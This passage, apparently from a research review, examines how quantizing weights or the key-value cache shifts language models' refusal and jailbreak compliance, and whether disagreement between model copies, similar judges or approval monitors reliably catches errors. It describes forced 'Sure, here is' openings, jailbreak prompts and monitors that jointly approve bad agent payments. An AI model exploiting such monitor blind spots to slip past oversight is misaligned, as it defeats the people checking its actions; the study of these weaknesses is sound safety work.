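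The forced start puts many replies near the boundary between complying and refusing, so ordinary traffic should have a lower floor. Operators can measure the floor for their own system. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites earlier work that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the software, switching engines or regrouping the inputs. It measures such a floor for a decision encoder, a model that outputs its choice in one pass, as many student classifiers do.

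### Two 4-bit shifts in opposite directions

The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original. Under the automatic judge, the rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, an increase of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8). The judge labelled the two models' replies differently on 101 prompts. The 4-bit copy gave the harmful reply on 68 of these, and the original on 33.

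Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which build had written which. On those 101 prompts, Kaya found harm only in the 4-bit reply in 34 cases and only in the original's in 9. Weighted to represent all 562 prompts, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. One likely reason for the larger estimate is that most replies were cut off at 128 tokens, and Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver harmful content, whereas the judge usually required the content to be present. Kaya was the only person labelling, and the direction of the shift is better established than its size.

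Kaya tested Llama-3.2-3B on 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. When the model wrote its own opening, it complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 8-bit copy's rate was only 1.3 points below the 16-bit model's, which is consistent with no change. When Kaya forced the replies to begin "Sure, here is", the 4-bit drop disappeared.

The drop doesn't mean that quantization made Llama better at recognising harm, because the 4-bit copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 9.5% to 15.2%. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse requests because of their style, although Kaya hadn't planned this comparison in advance and didn't correct it for the number of tests. Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either setting.

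### The pattern of the rounding error

A 4-bit copy differs from its original by one particular set of rounding errors. Its behaviour could change because of that set or because any disturbance of the same size would have a similar effect. To find out which, Kaya subtracted the original weights W from the restored 4-bit weights to obtain the error E, then built new models at 16-bit precision:

- *Scaled:* W + aE, where a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit copy, a = ½ halves the error and a = 2 doubles it.
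- *Mirrored:* W − E, which reverses the sign of every error.
- *Shuffled:* the same error values, moved to different weights within each group of 64.
- *Gaussian:* random noise with the same overall size as the error in each row of weights.

The table shows each build's change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points. The last two rows show ordinary 4-bit copies made by other methods. Q4_K_M is a popular format from llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers.

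| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

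The effect grew almost in proportion to the error, and reversing the error reversed the estimated effect. The six random builds averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Kaya concludes that each shift came from the specific rounding error and not just its size. The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama, whose three shuffled builds averaged about −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift. Part of Llama's change may therefore come from having errors of those magnitudes in those groups. Six random builds also give only a rough estimate of a typical disturbance's effect.

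The controls show why a developer can't rely on the usual measures of quality. At half the error, Llama predicted ordinary text about as well as before but already complied 5.8 points less often. Another 4-bit format, MXFP4, harmed text prediction the most in all three models but didn't shift Qwen2.5-3B under a forced start. Even Q4_K_M, which shifted neither model, changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Kaya recommends comparing each build with its original and running a null alongside.

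### Why audits of quantized models disagree

Kaya's result may explain why several audits reached different conclusions. By Kaya's account, the largest of these, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), covers 66 quantized variants and finds no method consistently safest. An earlier version with 24 settings already shows the ranking of methods reversing between models. The researchers asked each model 1,067 difficult safety questions and had a language model judge the replies, after finding that it agreed with human labels 92% of the time. With the 4-bit method QUIK, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies 93% of the time, as often as the unquantized model, while Mistral-7B fell from 85% to 76%. AWQ was the safest 4-bit method for Mistral, at 83%, but reduced Llama's rate to 90%.

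*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. AWQ changed refusal rates, as scored by a judge model, by as much as 57 points and GPTQ by as much as 51, while no Q4_K_M build changed its rate by more than 3. In nine of the 51 combinations, refusals fell by at least 10 points while the quality of ordinary replies improved or fell by at most 2. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ. A developer who skipped safety tests on models that passed a quality test could have approved all nine.

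The way researchers count refusals can change these results. Kadadekar also reports a direct refusal measure, which fell most, by 68 points, for a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama. A method that searches replies for set phrases differed from the judge by up to 65 points. That largest gap was for a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, so the evidence that Q4_K_M keeps refusal rates steady depends partly on the judge being accurate. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on about 90% of labels and changed no major finding, but no human checked the labels.

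Both studies tested an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's copy refused plainly worded harmful requests 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with disguised requests (jailbreak prompts) about as often as the original. Differences between the builds could explain this, because AWQ copies made with different sample text or software can have different rounding errors. But the studies also used different kinds of prompts and measured refusal differently, so the build may not be the only cause.

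Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya found a reliable internal sign of which builds would change their safety behaviour. Earlier work had traced refusal in chat models largely to one direction in their activations. In Kadadekar's tests, that direction was nearly the same before and after quantization, even in copies that refused far less. Kaya found that quantization moved Qwen2.5-3B's activations the expected way along this direction, but other builds moved almost as far with no change in behaviour. Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on how varied the openings of refusals became. It flagged 22 of 45 builds for safety testing, including all nine dangerous ones and one borderline case. However, Kadadekar had set the screen's weights and thresholds on those same builds, so it would need to be recalibrated for others.

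### Quantizing the key-value cache

A model can also run at lower precision without changing its weights. As it generates text, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer to avoid recomputing them. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, so operators often quantize it to save memory. Rounding the cache introduces new errors with every token, and their size depends on the text, whereas rounding the weights introduces a fixed error when the developer makes the copy. Cache precision is set in the serving software, so two operators running identical weights may get different behaviour.

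In June 2026, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven chat models. Their main measure looks only at requests the model refused with a 16-bit cache:

conditional flip rate = refusals that became compliance / all refusals with a 16-bit cache

The rate for Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.2% at 8 bits and 90.3% at 4 bits. For LLaMA-3.1-8B it was 0.8% at 4 bits, 1.7% at 3 bits and 58.1% at 2 bits. A 4-bit cache removed most of Qwen's refusals but almost none of LLaMA's.

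Quantization damaged Qwen's general abilities as well as its safety behaviour. At 6 bits it was already failing to predict ordinary text, and the share of formatting instructions it followed had fallen from 69.5% to 16.8%. A standard quality test would have caught this damage. Mistral-7B is more worrying because at 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 3%.

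The conditional flip rate counts changes in only one direction, so it can't distinguish a real shift from the two-way noise in Kaya's null. LLaMA's rate of 0.8% at 4 bits is about four of 484 refusals, too few to show a shift. The losses of 58% and 90% are far too large to be such noise.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to outliers, which make rounding coarser in a cache, as they do in weights. If the signals behind refusal are among the smaller numbers, coarse rounding erases them. The numeric format matters as well as the bit count. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, two 8-bit floating-point formats produced flip rates of 30.3% and 7.1% for Qwen, compared with 0.2% for evenly spaced 8-bit values. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4 cut the rate from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

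At very low precision, a model can lose its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A copy in that state would probably both miss harmful content and flag harmless content if used as a judge.

### Recognising danger and refusing it

Most of these experiments measure refusal, but a judge has to detect harm in text it did not write. A chat model may help with a request it can identify as dangerous, or refuse one without distinguishing it from a harmless request. Refusal results are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a quantized judge detects harm.

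Kharinaev and colleagues' data show how much the two abilities can differ. Besides judging the models' replies, they gave the models SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model understands safety concepts. The table gives both results for versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including a 16-bit version from which other researchers had removed the tendency to refuse.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies | Safety questions answered correctly |
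|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 93.1% | 73.9% |
| Refusal removed, 16-bit | 63.3% | 73.9% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 72.5% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 74.6% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 63.3% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 59.8% |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 54.7% |

Removing refusal cut safe replies by 30 points without lowering the average test score. The 2-bit AQLM copy lost only 4 points of safe replies but 14 points on the test. A developer who approved this copy as a judge because it still refused harmful requests could have overlooked a large loss of understanding.

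Averages can also hide changes in particular categories of harm. The QUIK copy scored slightly higher than its original overall, but its score rose from 46.4% to 64.5% on questions about illegal activities and fell from 84.5% to 78.9% on privacy and property. A monitor with the same changes would need new alarm thresholds for some categories despite its better average. Answering multiple-choice questions is easier than judging a long transcript, so these scores may understate the effect of quantization on a working monitor.

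In *Silent Alarm* (July 2026), Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues tried to measure a model's recognition of dangerous prompts from its internal state instead of its reply. They read this state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and used the Jacobian lens to convert it into a list of words the model is ready to use. For each prompt, they counted the words about refusal, risk and illegality among the top 100 in each layer and added up the counts. Their main score, SafetyAUC, is the AUROC of this total for telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

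The harmless prompts used alarming wording so that a model could not score well just by reacting to words such as "kill".

The researchers tested six models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and compared the internal scores with separate grades of the models' replies. They report that the score separated models with strong and weak internal safety mechanisms, and that the effects of quantization differed substantively across the formats. The method could help a developer check whether a copy that refuses less often has stopped detecting danger or still detects it but no longer acts on it. But the method depends on a fixed word list, and a model that represents the right words internally may still give the wrong verdict.

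The judge model that labelled the replies in Kaya's study was itself quantized, a 4-bit copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It labelled 21.1% of Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start replies as harmful, whereas the hand labels gave 38.3%. Much of that gap came from replies cut off partway, and Kaya didn't run the judge at 16 bits, so the result doesn't show how much quantization contributed. Cruz Filho and colleagues did make that comparison for their 0.5-billion-parameter student classifier, and its macro-F1 fell at 8 bits. This drop is a reason to test a small guard separately, even in a format that left the refusal rates of larger chat models unchanged.

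## Experiments on disagreement between models as a warning sign

Disagreement between a student and its teacher is an effective warning sign in factory inspection, where engineers deliberately train the student on a narrower range of data than the teacher. Developers of language models, by contrast, design copies to match the original as widely as possible. In a direct test on two small language models, disagreement between such copies added little information beyond the original's probabilities.

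### Students that have seen only normal images

A factory usually has many pictures of good products but few of each possible defect. Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019), in *Uninformed Students*, therefore built a defect detector that learns only from good products:

1. A teacher network learns to convert each small patch of an image into 128 numbers that describe it. It learns from ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs.
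2. Three students with the teacher's architecture, but random starting weights, learn to reproduce those numbers on images of defect-free products.
3. For each pixel of a new image, the detector measures how far the students' average output is from the teacher's and how much the students differ from one another.
4. It puts the two measures on a common scale and adds them. A high total marks a likely defect.

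The students learn to match the teacher only on patches of good products, so their training doesn't determine what they output for a scratch. The teacher can describe a scratch because it has learned from enough varied images. The students also start from different random weights and tend to make different errors, so the detector measures the spread among their outputs.

The researchers tested the method on MVTec AD, which has over 5,000 images of 15 kinds of object and texture. They scored how well the areas it marked overlapped the real defects, with 1 as the maximum. With a single patch size, the method scored 0.857, compared with 0.790 for the best alternative they tested. Combining three patch sizes raised its score to 0.914. In a simpler test, they trained students on one class of image and treated every other class as abnormal. The AUROC was 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.82 for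 the small photographs of CIFAR-10, where comparing each image with its nearest training example did equally well.

The method works less well if the students learn to imitate the teacher on defects too. Batzner, Heckler and König (2023), in *EfficientAD*, observed that more training images can cause this. Training on fewer images would make the student miss some of the normal variation between products, so they changed the training loss in two ways. The student learns only from the 0.1% of output values where it currently differs most from the teacher. The loss also penalises any nonzero output on random ImageNet photographs, so the student doesn't learn to imitate the teacher on unrelated images. The resulting detector takes about 2 milliseconds per image.

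*Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (Park, Seo and Kim, 2025) combines two students with different weaknesses. One reconstructs the teacher's description of each patch, and the other learns only the teacher's summaries of the whole image. The table gives their AUROC when a single detector covers every class in a collection. MVTec LOCO includes products whose parts are all normal but wrongly combined.

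| Student | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch reconstruction | 99.6% | 82.5% | 71.0% |
| Whole-image summaries | 96.6% | 79.2% | 97.7% |
| Both | 99.7% | 86.1% | 97.8% |

Both students are designed to avoid the "identical shortcut", where a student learns to pass the teacher's features through unchanged and so reproduces defects as accurately as normal parts. *Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) also warns that students in such detectors can overgeneralise and match the teacher on abnormal images.

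These detectors work because the student's training leaves out the cases the operator wants to find. A quantized copy has no such gap because it is made from the original's finished weights. A general-purpose distilled copy learns from varied text, which tends to close the gap, as extra images do. A developer could instead distill a student only on ordinary conversations and treat disagreement as a sign of an unusual one, but these image experiments don't show whether that would work for text.

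### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even if it worked, such a student would detect unfamiliar conversations, which are not necessarily the ones the monitored model handles badly. This matters less in factory inspection, where a screw that looks unlike all the good ones is probably defective.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how many of an image classifier's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. They simulated the detector using their knowledge of which images came from outside the classifier's training distribution. The test covered 27 datasets and two network architectures. The unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown classes, had changes such as blur or extra brightness, or contained small alterations designed to cause errors.

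With unknown classes, the perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93. It caught every unknown object, all of which the classifier necessarily got wrong, but missed the classifier's errors on familiar images. Recall was even lower for the other two kinds. The detector also rejected many correct answers. One classifier's accuracy, for example, fell from 94% on the original images to 80% on brightened ones, so rejecting every brightened image would mostly discard correct answers.

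These recall figures also depend on how many unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar images and on all of 10,000 images from unknown classes. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 500 unfamiliar images, it catches 500 of 1,100 errors, or 45%. A monitor that does well on a test set full of unfamiliar images could therefore miss most errors in ordinary traffic.

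Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on whether they were scored on detecting unfamiliar images or the classifier's errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects an input when the classifier's internal activations fall outside the range seen in training. When the researchers fitted it without the training images that the classifier got wrong, its recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77 and its precision stayed at 0.68. A comparable step for a disagreement alarm would be to remove the monitored model's known errors from the student's transfer set, so the student doesn't learn to repeat them.

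### Two precisions of one language model

Khan and T tested whether disagreement between two copies of a language model reveals wrong answers. They used two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. An 8-bit copy of each answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions on science, general knowledge and everyday situations, and a lower-precision copy processed the same prompts.

In the scores below, p8 and pL are the probabilities that the 8-bit and lower-precision copies give to the options, and a is the 8-bit copy's answer. A higher score should mean that the answer is more likely to be wrong.

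- *Entropy*, −Σ p8 · log p8, measures the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when all options have equal shares.
- *Flip* is 1 if the copies choose different answers and 0 if they choose the same one.
- *Drop*, 1 − pL(a), is the probability that the lower-precision copy gives to options other than a.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares the full distributions. It averages the KL divergence of p8 and of pL from the midpoint between them.

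Khan and T chose the best combination of copy and score on half the questions and tested it on the other half. For both models, they chose the drop score with a 6-bit copy. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. "Cost" is the extra data fetched from memory, relative to one 8-bit pass. "Confidence" combines entropy with two similar measures of the 8-bit copy's certainty. The last two rows use a second 8-bit pass with the options in a different order.

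| Score | Extra cost | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Drop, 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence and 6-bit disagreement | 0.76 | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Drop, reordered options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| Confidence and reordered options | 1.00 | 0.742 | 0.815 |

The 6-bit copy detected errors about as well as entropy, which requires no second copy. For the smaller model, the difference was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.011). The two scores mostly ranked the same questions as doubtful (rank correlation 0.83), as one would expect if rounding mainly disturbs answers that were already close to a tie.

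An alarm that triggers whenever the copies' answers differ would do worse, because it does not measure how strongly they disagree. The smaller model's 6-bit copy changed 15.8% of the answers, while the 8-bit copy was wrong on 50.5% of the questions. Even if every changed answer had been an error, the alarm would have caught only 31% of the errors.

### Why a rougher copy was a worse alarm

Lowering the precision further produced more disagreement but less information about errors. Over all questions, the smaller model's drop score had an AUROC of 0.688 with the 6-bit copy, 0.550 with a 4-bit copy that used the same group size, and 0.472 with a 3-bit copy. The 4-bit copy changed half of the answers, so a changed answer gave little information about any particular question.

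At 3 bits the relation reversed, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than guessing. This copy answered 24.6% of the questions correctly, about the same as random choice. If such a copy gives each of four options a probability of 25%, it differs greatly from an 8-bit copy that gives one option 97%, but hardly at all from one that gives its top option 30%. The largest disagreements therefore fall on the 8-bit copy's most confident answers, which are more often right. A developer who only counted disagreements could mistake the 3-bit copy for the most sensitive monitor.

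To test whether the signal came from rounding specifically, Khan and T added random noise to the smaller model's original weights, matching the average size of the noise to that of the 4-bit rounding error. Three noisy copies had AUROCs between 0.531 and 0.649, compared with 0.550 for the rounded copy. Khan and T found no evidence that rounding reveals errors better than other disturbances of the same size. However, they ran this control only at 4 bits, where the rounded copy was already badly damaged.

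This is compatible with Kaya's finding that particular rounding errors shifted a model's refusals, because a rounding error can change a model's average behaviour without reliably predicting the model's mistakes.

Combining the 6-bit copy's disagreement scores with the smaller model's confidence raised AUROC by 0.009 on the test half. In a further check on all the questions, the gain was 0.008, and it disappeared when Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions of the same type and similar entropy. The small gain therefore came from how the copy responded to individual questions.

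### Reordering the options

Running the 8-bit model a second time with the options moved by one position predicted errors much better than using the 6-bit copy. Khan and T scored each answer by how much probability the model gave to options other than that answer after the move. The AUROC of this score was 0.732 for the smaller model. The score was most useful for the third of answers with the lowest entropy, 29.5% of which were still wrong. For these answers, the AUROC was 0.755 for reordering, 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the 6-bit copy.

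The table shows three of these confident answers, with the probability each pass gave to the original answer.

| Question | 8-bit answer | 8-bit copy | 6-bit copy | 8-bit, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic of a developed country | wrong | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.294 |
| What determines a state's foreign policy in systemic theories | wrong | 0.855 | 0.238 | 0.321 |
| What happens to water vapour in rising air | right | 0.816 | 0.309 | 0.764 |

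Only reordering cast doubt on the first answer. Both methods cast doubt on the second, and the 6-bit copy would have raised a false alarm on the third. Khan and T picked these examples from groups defined by outcome, so the examples don't show how common each case is.

Language models' answers to multiple-choice questions are known to depend on where the options appear. A lower-precision copy gets the same layout and has nearly the same weights, so it probably shares the original's bias toward certain positions. Moving the options can reveal an answer that depended on that bias. Reordering scores also had a much weaker rank correlation with entropy, 0.47, so they added more information beyond entropy. But the comparison is not exact, because reordering takes about a third more compute than a 6-bit pass, and Khan and T didn't try reordering with the 6-bit copy.

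When a larger model was available, passing it more questions was a better use of compute than either kind of second pass. Khan and T simulated a cascade in which Qwen3-1.7B answered the questions that looked most doubtful. With 20% of questions passed on, accuracy was 56.7% when they were selected by reordering and 53.9% when they were selected by entropy. But reordering requires extra compute. Using that compute to pass on more questions, selected by entropy, let the larger model answer 51% of all questions and raised accuracy to 61.3%.

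These results apply to two small models from one family, with rounding simulated in memory by the simplest method. Larger models usually tolerate quantization better, so their quantized copies might disagree with them less often but more informatively, or might miss more errors. The study also included no safety task, and choosing a wrong answer in a science quiz differs from giving a harmful reply or acting dishonestly as an agent. Free text has no answer options to reorder. Rewording a request or changing the order of evidence might have a similar effect, but Khan and T didn't test that.

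### Errors shared by separately trained models

A monitor trained separately from the model it monitors doesn't inherit that model's errors through distillation, but it may still make the same ones. Raw agreement between the two models is a poor measure of shared errors because it also rises as the models become more accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, that corrects for accuracy. For questions with n options each:

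observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)

chance agreement = a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for each option, and a₁ and a₂ are their average probabilities for the correct option. The chance formula assumes that the models err independently and spread their wrong answers evenly. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as expected under these assumptions, and a higher value means they agree more.

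Suppose two pairs of models answer four-option questions, and each model puts all its probability on one answer. Both pairs agree on 85% of the questions, but the models in one pair are each 90% accurate and those in the other are each 50% accurate.

| | Both 90% accurate | Both 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance agreement | 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813 | 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.333 |
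| CAPA | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| One model's errors repeated by the other | at most 25% | 70% to 85% |

The last row follows from the accuracies and the agreement rate. The first pair can give the same wrong answer on at most 2.5% of all questions, which is a quarter of either model's errors. A disagreement alarm using the first pair would therefore catch at least 75% of one model's errors, compared with between 15% and 30% for the second pair.

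### Judges and the models they resemble

Shared errors also affect monitors that judge a finished answer. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine language models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The judges marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the solutions. The accuracies and CAPA values came from the multiple-choice answers.

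All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, however, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Accuracy explains part of that correlation, because stronger models tend to resemble strong judges and also deserve higher marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. It was weaker for the larger judges but remained statistically significant for all of them.

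One likely reason is that a judge without the solution has to rely on its own answer. If it would have made the same mistake, it will probably mark the mistake as correct. A faithful copy judging its original would be an extreme case of this. However, this study shows only a correlation, and it used exam questions, not harmful behaviour. To show that similarity itself causes the leniency, researchers would have to make a judge less similar to the other models without making it less capable.

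A more capable judge may not avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups, on both MMLU-Pro and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. CAPA corrects for accuracy, so the more capable models agreed on more of the same wrong answers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

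Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may differ in current ones. The trend is consistent with the high rate of shared wrong answers that Kim and colleagues measured. A monitor from another developer therefore avoids inherited errors, but its errors may still not be independent of the larger model's.

### Monitors that read different evidence

Monitors may share fewer errors when given different information than when given different training. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested both kinds of variety in monitors that approve payments proposed by an AI agent. The study used twelve monitors built from small open models, one for each combination of four model families and three evidence sources. Each monitor checked the payment against its assigned source.

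Zanolini ran a pilot and then a second study on new data, fixing the hypotheses and success criteria for each before querying any model. In the pilot, Zanolini assumed that the same groups of monitors would fail together whether the error was approving bad payments or blocking good ones. The results contradicted this, so the second study examined the two kinds of failure separately.

In the second study, monitors wrongly approved payments together only when they read the same source of evidence, even if they came from different model families. This happened in all three groups that shared a source. Later tests on four larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, showed the same pattern, although Zanolini had not preregistered those tests.

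Wrongful refusals were more widely shared among the twelve small monitors, occurring across both families and sources. In the worst case, the only monitors that approved a good payment all read the same source, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could have both blocked every bad payment and allowed every good one.

Zanolini caused these failures deliberately, so the results don't show how often monitors fail together in ordinary use. They also cover only actions that can be checked against independent records. A harmful chat reply often has no such record, but an agent's payments and file changes often have one. For these actions, an operator could give a copy of the monitored model a source that the original didn't read. The copy could then also distinguish cases that look the same in the original's text.

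### The value of a cheap second opinion

The best argument for a disagreement alarm is that it runs on live traffic without labels or a definition of harm. But Khan and T needed labelled questions to choose the copy and the score, and to discover that the 3-bit alarm worked backwards. An operator therefore needs some labelled cases from the intended task before relying on the alarm.

A second argument is that disagreement can be added to a model's confidence rather than replace it. Adding the 6-bit scores gave Qwen3-0.6B a small gain. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was 0.003 on the test half, too small to distinguish from zero, but a statistically significant 0.004 when Khan and T used all the questions. These gains could justify using a copy that is already in memory, but they are a weak reason to buy hardware to run one. The reordering results suggest changing what the second pass reads before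 changing the precision of the weights.

A model can also learn more from another model that was trained differently. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones across 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two models' errors had been less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The smaller models' labels were apparently most useful where they contained knowledge that the larger models lacked. This is a reason to consider training a student classifier with a teacher whose strengths differ from those of the student's base model, provided the teacher's verdicts are accurate enough to learn from.

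## Testing for gaps between student and teacher, and how gaps can be exploited

A benchmark measures how often a student and its teacher differ on its own inputs, but it may omit the inputs that matter most for monitoring. Developers can have a program search for inputs on which the two models give different answers or, for small networks, prove a limit on how far the models' outputs can differ. They can also use labelled cases to set the student's alarm threshold, which puts a statistical limit on its errors whether or not it matches the teacher.

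### Searching for flips

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. It doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a computer can try as many inputs as time allows. *TensorFuzz* (2018) compared a 32-bit digit classifier with its 16-bit version, and the two agreed on every image in the MNIST test set. A search program then repeatedly altered some of those images and found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from. The same number of random changes found none.

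Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *DiffChaser*, made the search more direct. Flips are most likely where a network's top options are nearly tied, so DiffChaser looks for such inputs in four steps:

1. It makes 1,000 slightly noisy versions of an image that both networks label the same way.
2. It measures the gap between a network's two highest logits on each version and prefers small gaps.
3. It mixes pixels from the better versions and changes some pixels at random.
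4. It repeats the second and third steps until the two networks label one version differently or time runs out.

The researchers gave DiffChaser 100 images for each of three networks and two minutes per image. It found a flip for every image when they had reduced all of a network's weights from 32 to 16 bits, and for 82% to 95% of images when they had reduced the precision of only 1% of the weights. TensorFuzz succeeded on at most 40%. DiffChaser also found flips after conversions that involved no quantization, for 4% to 18% of images when a model was moved to TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for phones, and for 85% to 100% when it was moved to Apple's CoreML.

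DiffChaser looks for inputs that confuse one network, which is only an indirect sign that two networks differ. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built DFLARE, which compares the two networks at every step. It blurs an image, adds noise or changes pixels, and keeps the result if this widens the difference between the networks' top probabilities. If the difference stays about the same, it favors images that produce outputs that no earlier image produced.

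On 21 pairs of original and compressed networks, DFLARE altered each of 500 starting images until the two networks labelled it differently. This took 25 tries and half a second on average, compared with about 3,640 tries and 52 seconds for DiffChaser. On three large networks for ImageNet photographs, DiffChaser succeeded for 12% to 21% of images within its three-minute limit.

The table gives DFLARE's results for two networks that classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Pruning removes weights that have little effect.

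| Original and compressed version | Original's accuracy | Compressed version's accuracy | Average tries per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, quantized | 87.5% | 87.1% | 26.2 |
| VGG-16, pruned | 87.5% | 88.4% | 5.8 |
| VGG-16, distilled | 87.5% | 87.6% | 5.8 |
| ResNet-20, quantized | 89.4% | 88.9% | 10.2 |
| ResNet-20, pruned | 89.4% | 89.9% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-20, distilled | 89.4% | 74.6% | 3.9 |

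The distilled VGG-16 was as accurate as its teacher, but DFLARE needed fewer than six tries to find inputs that the two models classified differently. DFLARE took longer to find such inputs for the quantized models, as expected, since quantization changes the weights very little.

The number of tries DFLARE needs may be a useful measure. Tian and colleagues altered between 10% and 50% of a network's weights and found that the more weights they altered, the fewer tries DFLARE needed (correlations of about −0.97). They then pruned a different layer in each of thirteen copies of VGG-16. The copies had nearly the same accuracy (86.24% to 86.37%), but the number of tries distinguished them. A developer could use such a search to choose between copies that score about the same on a benchmark.

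A successful search shows that flips exist near ordinary inputs, but not that users will often meet them. Many are near ties, which also appear in Kaya's 8-bit null. Flips on which the original was confident are more worrying for a monitor, because an operator can't find them by reviewing uncertain verdicts. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) found that most flips were near ties, but in 238 the original's margin was above 0.95. All 238 came from 8-bit TensorFlow Lite versions, and 226 were in CIFAR-10. A search limited to near ties could miss such cases.

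Tian and colleagues also tested adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Of 10,000 aimed at compressed digit classifiers, the original and compressed versions disagreed on only about 19 on average. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the two would therefore have flagged almost none of them.

DFLARE also worked on speech recognition, where it needed six to eight tries per recording. In one case, one version of the model transcribed "assumed" and the other "summed". DFLARE counted any difference between transcripts as a flip, but a disagreement alarm on free text shouldn't treat every difference in wording as a disagreement. A student classifier outputs a single label, which is easier to compare. However, it is hard to alter a prompt without changing whether it is harmful, because changing even one word can change the correct label,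 while adding a little noise to a photograph rarely does.

### Repairing the flips

Tian and colleagues used the flips they found to train a small repair network for each pair. The repair network takes the compressed network's probabilities as input and predicts the original's label. They trained it on 400 flips and 400 images on which the two networks agreed, then tested it on 100 of each.

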